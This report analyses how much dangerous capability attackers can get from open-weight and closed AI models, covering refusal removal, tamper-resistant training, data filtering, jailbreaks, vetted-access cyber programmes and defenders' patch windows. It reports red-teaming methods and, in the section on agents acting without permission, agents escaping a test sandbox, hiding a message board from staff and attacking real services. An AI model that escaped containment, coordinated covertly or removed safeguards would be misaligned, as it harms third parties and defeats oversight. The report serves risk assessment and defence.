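FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, has measured what the loss of refusals does to models of different sizes. Dombrowski and colleagues define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimate effective capability by multiplying two scores:

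effective capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless in themselves. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers. The researchers multiply the two scores because a model that refuses every request or gets every answer wrong is of no use to an attacker.

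The tests covered five models from Meta's Llama 3 family, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. On the biology questions, accuracy in the Llama family rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing safeguards barely changed it. But most of the published models answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, while some of the altered versions answered up to 95%.

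The safety gap widens with model size because effective capability is capability multiplied by compliance. At 5% compliance, the smallest model's effective capability is 0.55 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03 and the largest's is 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.04. If removing safeguards raised compliance to 95% for both, the scores would become 0.52 and 0.81, and the safety gap would be 0.49 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. A developer who tested only the published versions would see almost no increase in danger with size.

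These absolute numbers are too high for the small models, because guessing can score well on multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the same biology questions. The smallest Llama's 55% is therefore weak evidence that it knows much biology, and knowledge probably grows faster with model size than the scores show. The formula also multiplies accuracy on harmless questions by willingness to answer harmful ones. If a model is less accurate on the harmful questions, the product overstates how useful the model would be.

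Whether removing safeguards reduces a model's capability depends on the method. One method lowered accuracy on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Another caused no noticeable loss. Multiple-choice scores held up under both methods, so a tester who relied on them would have missed the damage from the first. OpenAI's team also removed gpt-oss's refusals while keeping its general ability intact. The safest assumption for a baseline is that a competent attacker can remove refusals without losing capability, especially from the large models that matter most.

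Both model families date from 2024, and their developers gave them fairly ordinary safeguards. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that two families aren't enough to establish a general pattern. A model that resisted tampering might have a much smaller gap.

### Training models to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to build refusals or gaps in knowledge that survive further training. Some methods fine-tune the model while simulating an attacker's attempts to undo the protection. Others try to disrupt the model's internal processing of hazardous topics. Circuit breaking, one of the better-performing methods, scrambles how the model processes harmful text without changing how it processes harmless text.

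These defences have mostly failed when outsiders tested them. Designers often report that their methods withstand harmful training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that in tests by other teams, the best defence lasted only several hundred training steps, where each step is one update to the model's parameters based on a small batch of examples. They also found that ordinary safety training often failed within dozens of steps.

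The designers' figures are higher partly because they train and test their defences against a narrow range of attacks. Dombrowski and colleagues cite a durability study by Qi and colleagues (2024), in which small changes to the attack defeated safeguards that their designers had presented as tamper-resistant. Defences that did survive repeated fine-tuning usually reduced the model's general knowledge and fluency, which gives developers a reason not to use them.

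A safeguard can also fail without an attacker. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models protected by circuit breaking, the models quickly lost that protection even though the training text was harmless. Many businesses fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary purposes, so a safeguard that can't survive this will be missing from many of the copies in use.

Casper and colleagues don't expect any defence to be permanent, since enough training on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. The realistic goal is to make this expensive. They doubt that current methods do so, because several thousand steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

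### Filtering the training data

If later training can't reliably suppress knowledge, a developer can try to keep the model from acquiring it. *Deep Ignorance*, by AISI and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, tested this for biology. The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on the same text without documents related to biological threats.

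The filter first searched each document for terms associated with the topic, and about 92% of the pretraining documents passed without further checks. A small classifier could then read the rest and decide which to exclude. The checks used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the total. Even so, the model did as well as one trained on unfiltered data on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

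To measure what the filter had removed, the team discarded benchmark questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. They also scored each answer separately so that a model couldn't compare the options. On this stricter test, the filtered models did no better than chance.

Then the team tried to put the knowledge back. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text, over ten times more than the best defences added after pretraining could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning had no effect on them. A filtered model has no hidden knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to teach it the subject from the beginning.

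O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps isn't much training in absolute terms. Their own attacks took about 17 hours on two AI chips, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the main obstacle may be finding good training data. Making the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy datasets and evaluations cost over $200,000, and those are relatively harmless stand-ins for dangerous information. If so, filtering would protect mainly against people without money or expert help. An attacker with a laboratory and specialist staff could presumably produce the data, but would also have less need of the model.

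The filtered models lack the knowledge, but they can still use it when someone supplies it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text.

It's unclear how much this weakens the case for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find the information with a search tool, so can a person, and the model then adds little. But a novice might want help reading and combining technical papers. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than non-experts do, which suggests that a filtered model would also search badly. As far as they know, nobody has tested this in large models.

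The evidence for filtering comes from small, text-only models that are less capable than current ones, and it may not carry over to them. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is less encouraging. The company filtered hazardous biology out of the model's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that hadn't had the same reduction in biology data, and the two did about equally well on biology tests.

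Wallace and colleagues thought this might at least mean that an attacker couldn't gain much by restoring the missing biology text. A simpler reading is that halving the dataset was too mild a cut, since it leaves the model plenty to learn from. *Deep Ignorance* removed nearly everything its filter caught. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works probably depends a great deal on how developers do it, which outsiders can rarely check because model documentation seldom gives the amount of data removed.

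Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. For example, training models without toxic text hasn't reliably made them harder to push into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be offensive or to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact. They also tried adding deliberately false biology to the training, but this gave no clear improvement over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the threat-related tests.

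Filtering is harder still for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. Moonshot partly answered it by reducing the cyber-related training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which by the company's own figures lowered the model's exploit score by only about a tenth. On that evidence, filtering can set an open-weight model's hacking score back by some months of progress but can't remove the skill.

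### Unsolved problems in managing open weights

Casper and colleagues, including four AISI staff, set out 16 open technical problems in their review of open-weight risk. The problems concern filtering, tamper resistance, tests of tampering, and ways to release a model gradually and trace it afterwards.

In a staged release, a developer might keep part of the model on its own servers while users run the rest, so that it can watch how people use the model before publishing everything. Attackers might be able to reconstruct the hidden part, though. A developer could also publish an encrypted model that works only with inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. Even if these techniques worked, they would only delay attackers from getting the full weights.

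To find the strongest modified model available to attackers, a tester would need to know which altered versions exist and where they came from. Identifying marks that developers hide in a model can disappear after ordinary modifications, and tracing the ancestry of every model on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons with current methods. Testers can usually be sure of finding only the published version.

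Developers report little about any of this. The review examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight models from 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek R1 and GLM-4.5. Six mentioned some safety-related data selection, though sometimes for later training rather than pretraining. None mentioned training for tamper resistance, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens after malicious fine-tuning. The reviewers know of no published pre-release test of this kind for any other frontier open-weight model, though they caution that developers may do more than they document.

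### Published open-weight scores as floors

The main public scores for open-weight models come from evaluators who didn't try to make the models as dangerous as possible. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI left the built-in safeguards in place on every model it tested. AISI likewise made no special effort to improve the performance of the open-weight models it tested. Both sets of results are therefore lower bounds on what a capable attacker could achieve.

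How far the true figure lies above the floor depends partly on how much refusals affected the test. In hacking they had little effect, so removing them would have added almost nothing to these scores. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but never refused during ten exploit-building tasks, where the malicious purpose wasn't stated. V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, but complied after a few repeat attempts.

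Added skill is harder to allow for. As a rough guide, suppose extra effort raised an open-weight model's score on a hacking test from 40% to 44%, the largest gain that OpenAI's alternative methods produced for gpt-oss. That would multiply the odds of success by about 1.18, a gain of 28 points on CAISI's scale. The American frontier gained 54 points a month in general ability, so the extra effort would shorten the lag by about two weeks. The true figure may be somewhat larger, since benchmark percentages tend to understate differences in ability. A gain like the one Z.ai reports from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 would shorten the lag by much more.

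In biology, a published open-weight model's test score can greatly understate what an attacker could do with it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, but still refused some. CAISI treats this result as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it tried only different prompts, while an attacker with the weights can remove the refusals. On a test made of openly harmful questions, a published open-weight model may score close to zero while an altered copy beats the experts, as happened with gpt-oss. An analyst should discard such a near-zero score before calculating a baseline, and use either a version without refusals or a test whose questions are harmless enough that the model answers them all.

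Refusals can also make closed models' scores too low. CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, such as classifiers, but the refusals trained into them remained. If testers removed refusals from the open-weight model alone, the measured gap would shrink partly because the two models were treated differently. A fair measurement of ability would remove refusals from both, but only the closed model's developer can reliably remove them from that model. An estimate of what attackers can use should remove refusals only from the open-weight model, because attackers can alter its parameters but not those of a closed model.

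## What attackers can get from closed models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals, so its score without refusals is a fair estimate of what an attacker has. Most published scores for closed models come from versions the public can't use, because testers have the system-level safeguards turned off. AISI calls this common practice in frontier evaluations. An analyst who uses a closed score as the offensive baseline still has to work out how much of that ability an attacker could get.

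### Scores with the safeguards off

When AISI published GPT-5.5's scores on its cyber ranges, it stressed that they don't necessarily reflect what ordinary users can get, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. After the Zero Energy result in December, AISI said a real attacker would still have to get past the model's safeguards and monitoring, gain initial access to the target, and avoid or outpace its security team, Mathur reports.

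Turning off a model's safeguards usually means removing only the outer filters, as CAISI did, but the refusals trained into the model can matter more. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often a model completes requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing authentication or chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with all safeguards on and 2.0% with the outer ones removed. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

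Yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench in OpenAI's own tests, building working browser exploits, even though it refuses nearly every request in OpenAI's refusal test. This is probably because the two tests ask for similar skills in different terms. ExploitBench resembles an exercise from a security course, while many requests in the refusal test sound like preparation for a crime. What an attacker gets from a closed model therefore depends heavily on whether they can make an attack look like legitimate work.

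### CAISI's tests of the public versions

CAISI also tested the closed models Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as the public gets them, with system-level safeguards on, including any subject-specific classifiers the developer had set up. It ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese open-weight models without added safeguards, as a user could on their own server.

In one test, CAISI gave models ten ExploitBench tasks with a limit of 300 messages each, and counted how many messages a model completed before it, or the filters around it, began to block further steps. This count is more informative than whether the model ever refused, because a model that stops at message 200 may already have supplied most of an exploit. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, so it could use all 300 messages. CAISI also charts the closed models' counts, but its written findings cover only GLM-5.2.

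The second test used 30 cyber requests from CAISI, which range from planning an attack to evading common defences. CAISI made the malicious purpose explicit because many hacking tasks are equally useful to defenders. It gave the model each request alone, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals) worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 complied with few requests with or without the jailbreak. The jailbreak also tended to make its answers less detailed, so counting only how often a jailbroken model agrees to help can overstate what an attacker gains.

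GLM-5.2 complied with CAISI's biology questions more often than the American models did, with and without a jailbreak, though the other Chinese models complied more often still. CAISI scored these answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer would count as much as a correct one. The jailbreaks used in both sets were already public, so developers have had a chance to block them. Someone with a new one might get more out of any of these models.

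### BioTIER's test of 52 models

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* covers far more models. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts by hand and approved them in three rounds of review. SecureBio thinks models should refuse 249 of the prompts no matter who asks, because they seek the most dangerous information, and should answer another 149 only for verified researchers. It thinks models should answer the remaining 144 for everyone, since they are harmless, although some come close to dangerous subjects.

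SecureBio ran the prompts on 52 models from ten developers. The most cautious model refused almost all of the 398 prompts in the first two groups, while the least cautious refused fewer than 10%. A handful of highly capable closed models had the strongest safeguards. Even the best open-weight model refused less than half, so it answered at least 200 questions that a member of the public shouldn't get answered.

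Caution led to few wrongful refusals. Almost every model answered almost every harmless prompt, and the lowest-scoring model answered 75%. When cautious models wrongly refused, the question was usually close to a dangerous subject, so SecureBio thinks developers could reduce these errors by better defining the boundary between harmless and dangerous questions.

SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight models in capability. It concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. This is true for capabilities that open-weight models already have. But the safeguards still restrict access to the capabilities that only closed models have, and those are where the two baselines differ.

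The results also changed while SecureBio was finishing the study. Over three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% after Google added refusals in its API, while its refusals of harmless prompts didn't increase. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began refusing less, and Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed. A closed model's capability score stays valid for as long as the model exists, but a measure of what the public can get from it may be out of date within weeks. BioTIER also measures only refusals, and SecureBio hasn't yet tested jailbreaks or scored the quality of the answers.

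### Programmes for approved users

Developers now reserve some of their models' strongest hacking abilities for vetted customers. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 because it judged that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists launch partners including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more from over 15 countries, including power, water and telecom companies. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust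 enough for a general release.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had been relaxing safeguards on weaker models for vetted security teams. The new programme has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and incident investigation, and is open to security teams, open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests and is for organisations only. Specialized Access lets a small group test systems such as power grids and flight software, and Anthropic vets each member together with the US government.

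Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 at these levels on CyScenarioBench, a set of ten multi-stage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) also reports the result of running the model without any safeguards.

| Access to Claude Opus 5.5 | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | None |
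| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 (8%) |
| Red Team Access | None | 34 (68%) |
| No safeguards | None | 67.6% |

These figures roughly measure how much of a closed model's score each kind of user can reach. An ordinary customer gets none of it, a defender gets about an eighth, and an approved penetration tester gets all of it. But the company tested its own product, and neither account of the results mentions anyone trying to disguise the prompts, as an attacker would. The zero is therefore accurate for a customer who asks openly but too low for one who keeps trying disguised prompts.

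OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models with the outer cyber safeguards removed, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained for offensive testing. Applicants go through identity checks and sign legal statements. OpenAI monitors their use, and individual account holders have had to use hardware security keys since September. When a security company uses the models on a client's behalf, access stays with that company, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

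OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, the strongest model in Daybreak, to a few Red customers in November and rated it "Critical", the top level in its safety framework, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI says it beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. If an analyst uses Astra's score as the closed frontier in hacking, the figure may therefore be too low for approved users and much too high for everyone else.

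The public version of Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. It also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI has flagged as higher risk.

Security researchers have complained that the restrictions on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI's test gives the complaint some support, since Blue barely raised the share of completed requests. Anthropic's Defense Access also blocked most attempts. The tier's main purpose is investigation and repair, though, and teams can do much of that work without help carrying out a full attack.

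Giving more people access to a restricted model makes abuse more likely. If each approved account had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of being stolen or deliberately misused, the chance of at least one such case in a year would be about 18% with 200 accounts and 95% with 3,000. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. The real rate per account is unknown, and stronger checks should lower it, but analysts shouldn't assume that only defenders will use a restricted model.

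Monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, but Help Net Security reports a temporary exception for some organisations that already have approval to use its strongest models without retention. Anthropic would have less data to review if someone misused one of those accounts.

### Jailbreaks and ordinary accounts

Researchers keep finding ways around closed models' safeguards. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers can patch jailbreaks as they learn of them. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company retests the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

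A higher refusal rate also makes attackers easier for OpenAI to notice, because they have to send more requests and more of those are refused. At the rates in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, someone who wanted ten useful answers would need about 24 requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, 14 of them refused. With Astra they would need about 118 requests, 108 of them refused. An attacker with a jailbreak that isn't in OpenAI's test set might need far fewer requests.

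In the best-known case of serious misuse, the attackers used ordinary accounts. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The group told the model that the work was legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points in each campaign. The model also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work.

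Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent about ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. It stopped the group only after some of the break-ins had happened. A few months earlier, Anthropic had reported that a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand payment. OpenAI has also banned accounts that criminals used to automate malware campaigns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, and in November 2026 OpenAI said it was seeing more attempts at misuse.

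These disclosures can't show whether attackers prefer closed models. A developer can find and report misuse on its own servers, but it can't see what people do with a model they run on their own machines, so misuse of open-weight models will be underreported. News reports can also make it unclear which kind of model was used. ITPro mentions a ransomware strain from August 2025 that used "an OpenAI model". That appears to be PromptLock, which ran on the open-weight gpt-oss-20b and turned out to be a research prototype from New York University.

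### Stolen weights and copied skills

Someone who stole a closed model's weights could use it as freely as an open-weight model. No theft of a leading closed model's weights appears to have been publicly reported, but weights with restricted access have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum.

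Glasswing and Daybreak are safer in this respect because customers send requests to a hosted model and never receive the weights. A thief would have to break into the developer or its cloud provider, or get help from an insider. The developer might not notice the theft, since copying a file leaves the original in place. The thief would also need enough hardware to run a very large model, which states are more likely to have than criminals.

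Distillation, which means training another model on a closed model's answers, is a cheaper way than theft to get part of the same skill. OpenAI says more groups are trying this with its models. The developer is more likely to detect distillation than theft because it takes many requests. The copy also learns only from requests the closed model did not refuse. If the group publishes the resulting model, the open-weight scores will include its skill, so adding an allowance for distillation to the open-weight baseline would count that skill twice.

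### States with their own models

A state with strong AI companies doesn't need to get past anyone's safeguards. Its agencies might use a domestic company's model, including an unreleased one. Little is publicly known about how often this happens, and a foreign developer could neither detect nor stop it.

The best available clue is the difference between companies' in-house and published models. Moonshot's in-house version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which kept its cyber training data, beat the downloadable one by 9.5 points on the company's exploit test. A Chinese agency that could use the in-house version would be somewhat above the open-weight baseline but not necessarily level with the American closed frontier. American agencies are better placed. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026) describes how the company opened Mythos 5.2 to verified public-sector security teams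 in November, though for defence. Mediafax reports that Alex Zenla of the security company Edera also suspects American laboratories have more capable systems they haven't released.

A state without such companies starts from open-weight models and ordinary accounts, like a well-funded criminal group.

### Agents that act without permission

Closed models have also carried out attacks that no outsider ordered. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a vulnerability to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face and other services to look for a solution to their evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. The agents had set up a message board inside OpenAI's network without staff knowing. Nearly 700 agents coordinated the Hugging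 Face attack, according to a report covered in AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026).

OpenAI did not stop this attack in time. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI took a week to find this even though it had complete control of the models, machines and logs.

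Outside testers have had similar incidents. On 28 July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across several models. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was the model in most of the ten, and GPT-5.6 Sol in the rest. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers, and it says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. OpenAI lists another case at Irregular, which had meant to keep its hacking puzzles off the internet.

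These few incidents are the clearest documented cases of closed models attacking real targets with reduced safeguards. They happened because developers and testers run models in configurations that the public can't buy.

### Which attackers can use most of the closed score

The ranking below orders attackers by how much of the score without safeguards, taken as 100%, each could plausibly use against a target. It is a judgement, since nobody has measured these shares directly, and it doesn't reflect how common each attacker is.

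| Attacker, from largest share to smallest | Plausible share of the closed score | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Insider or thief with the weights | Nearly all | Getting the weights and the hardware to run them |
| Developer's or tester's agents acting without permission | Nearly all, for a few days | The developer notices and shuts them down |
| Someone abusing approved access to an offensive tier | Most | Identity checks and monitoring |
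| State with strong AI companies | Much of it, through its own models | How far those models trail the frontier |
| Skilled group using ordinary accounts | A moderate part, mostly on short tasks | Classifiers, refusals and account bans |
| Criminal with little skill using an ordinary account | Very little | Refusals that they can't get round |

It is hardest to estimate what the skilled group can get. Anthropic's blocked trials suggest this group would get almost nothing, but the 2025 espionage campaign shows that a capable group got a lot. Anthropic has probably strengthened its safeguards since then, and long attacks give a developer more chances to notice a pattern than short ones do.

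## How much time the lag gives defenders

Open-weight models have so far reached each level of hacking skill some months after closed ones, and defenders can use those months to prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can protect themselves. AISI uses a narrower term, preparation time, for the period in which cyber defenders with access to the strongest closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

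Toner was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from spreading indefinitely. She argues that this can't work for long, because the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly even while the cost of training the best model rises. She says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. To keep terrorists from gaining one particular skill, a government would have to monitor more people and smaller computers every year. She would rather delay the spread a little and make good use of that time.

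Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous abilities, so that preparation starts before any model has them. She thought the forecast was already clear enough in biology, where models were close to helping novices create known pathogens. Her examples of preparation include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many strains. The lag of a few months that SaferAI estimates for GLM-5.2 in biology wouldn't be long enough for most of this work.

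The length of the buffer also matters less to a society that adapts quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls this capacity to adapt "resilience" and urges more work on it as a complement to restricting what models can do.

### Exposure as a subtraction

If attackers had only open-weight models, the relation between the lag and the danger would be simple:

exposure = time defenders need − lag

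When the result is negative, defenders finish in time and exposure is zero. The time they need includes using the closed model to find a flaw, writing a fix and getting it onto users' machines.

The table below is an illustration, and the dates on which defenders find the flaws are invented. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*, serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took about two weeks to fix on average. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, studied a set of Firefox patches with a median wait of 19 days between the public fix and the release containing it. They say companies typically take many weeks or months to fix vulnerabilities, and the table assumes six months. The lag is AISI's four to seven months, rounded to 120 and 210 days.

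| Case | Finding the flaw | Writing the fix | Reaching users | Total | Exposure, 4-month lag | Exposure, 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, flaw found in the first month | 30 days | 14 days | 19 days | 63 days | None | None |
| Browser, flaw found in the fourth month | 110 days | 14 days | 19 days | 143 days | 23 days | None |
| Company system, flaw found in the first month | 30 days | 14 days | 180 days | 224 days | 104 days | 14 days |

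The three-month difference between estimates of the lag barely affects a browser maker that starts early, but it determines whether the slow company is exposed for two weeks or for more than three months.

The calculation also assumes that defenders start work on the day the closed model appears. Glasswing's first partners got Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Z.ai's weights for GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit test, were due around 28 August. The first partners had about 143 days, and the organisations that joined in June had less than three months. Organisations without access could only wait for their suppliers' fixes or improve their ordinary security.

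### Patch gaps after the window closes

For each level of skill, the lag gives defenders time only once, before open-weight models reach that level. After that, every new fix creates a patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out the flaw. Once an open-weight model can do this, users are exposed to each flaw for the patch gap minus the time it takes to build an exploit, regardless of the lag.

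Building the exploit used to be slow. Xiao and colleagues note that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers needed a month or more for 16 of 25 vulnerabilities. At that speed, a gap of 19 days protects most users.

Anthropic's experiment suggests it no longer does. The researchers took 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine and gave each model the public code change and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The models had no internet access, and the researchers removed the maintainers' test for the bug, which would have been a strong hint. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the 18 flaws. The first took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. A user who waited 19 days for the release would therefore have been exposed for more than 18 of them.

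The same model did about as well on Windows, where it had compiled programs but no source code. It turned eight of 21 kernel patches into attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for about $2,000 each. Microsoft's Autopatch service, probably among the faster ways to update company computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and forces a restart on day 11.

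These tests left out some of an attacker's work. The Firefox exploits ran against the engine alone, so the model didn't have to escape the sandbox that limits what a web page can do to the rest of the computer. Attackers also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

The choice of baseline greatly affects the answer. Opus 4.6 built only one Firefox exploit. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model available to download when the study came out or soon after, roughly matched Opus 4.6 on hacking tests. If it would also have matched Opus 4.6 on these patches, an analyst using the open-weight baseline in June would have expected attackers to exploit one of the 18 patches, compared with eight under the closed baseline.

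### Distillation and compute

The lag depends partly on how quickly other developers can reproduce a closed model's skills. Distillation could speed this up, because training on a stronger model's answers gives a developer worked solutions it would otherwise have to discover. Distillation can only begin once people can query the closed model.

The evidence that Chinese developers have closed the gap this way is disputed. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder, which finds some support for this in K3's uneven results. K3 is strong on general benchmarks but weak at building exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced offensive requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have seen few exploits. But K3 would show the same results if Moonshot had simply done little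 hacking training, as Moonshot says it deliberately did with K3.1 Pro.

Researchers at the security company Graphistry similarly suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment. Distillation is hard to believe as a full explanation, because GLM-5.2 came out 54 days after GPT-5.5, and Z.ai would have had to collect the answers, train on them and test the result in that time.

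There is also some direct evidence that copying isn't enough to explain the scores. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private test in which models had to find and exploit vulnerabilities the testers had discovered themselves, including an account takeover at a large American bank. GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6. The vulnerabilities weren't public, so neither model could have memorised them. However, the test had only ten scenarios, and a model can learn general skills from another model's answers and then improve on them.

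GLM-5.3 is probably the strongest evidence against distillation as the main source of hacking skill. Only approved partners could use Mythos Preview, so Z.ai would have had little chance to train on its exploits, yet GLM-5.3 nearly equalled it in under five months. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* offers Z.ai's training methods as another explanation. Z.ai put GLM-5.2 through a larger and more varied set of simulated tasks, many of them built by AI agents because its staff couldn't build enough. It rewarded the model for finding flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than Z.ai had intended. If so, the lag in that skill closed partly by accident, and a forecast based on Z.ai's plans would have missed it.

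Limited computing power is the other common explanation for the lag. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argues that China lacks the leading chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot got around the chip shortage by using Nvidia GB300 chips, which are subject to US export controls. A shortage would matter most to a company training a much larger model from scratch. It seems to have mattered less for GLM-5.3, since Z.ai kept GLM-5.2's underlying model and design and improved it only through further training. Export controls could therefore preserve a lead in general ability but do much less to protect the lead in hacking.

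### Z.ai's two-week delay

A developer can delay publishing the weights of a finished model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and immediately offered it through its own service, but held back the weights for about two weeks. Axios reports that the company wanted the time to test and strengthen its safety and security controls. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. It reserved the most sensitive hacking functions for those partners and verified users, under what KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* calls a "trusted access" programme.

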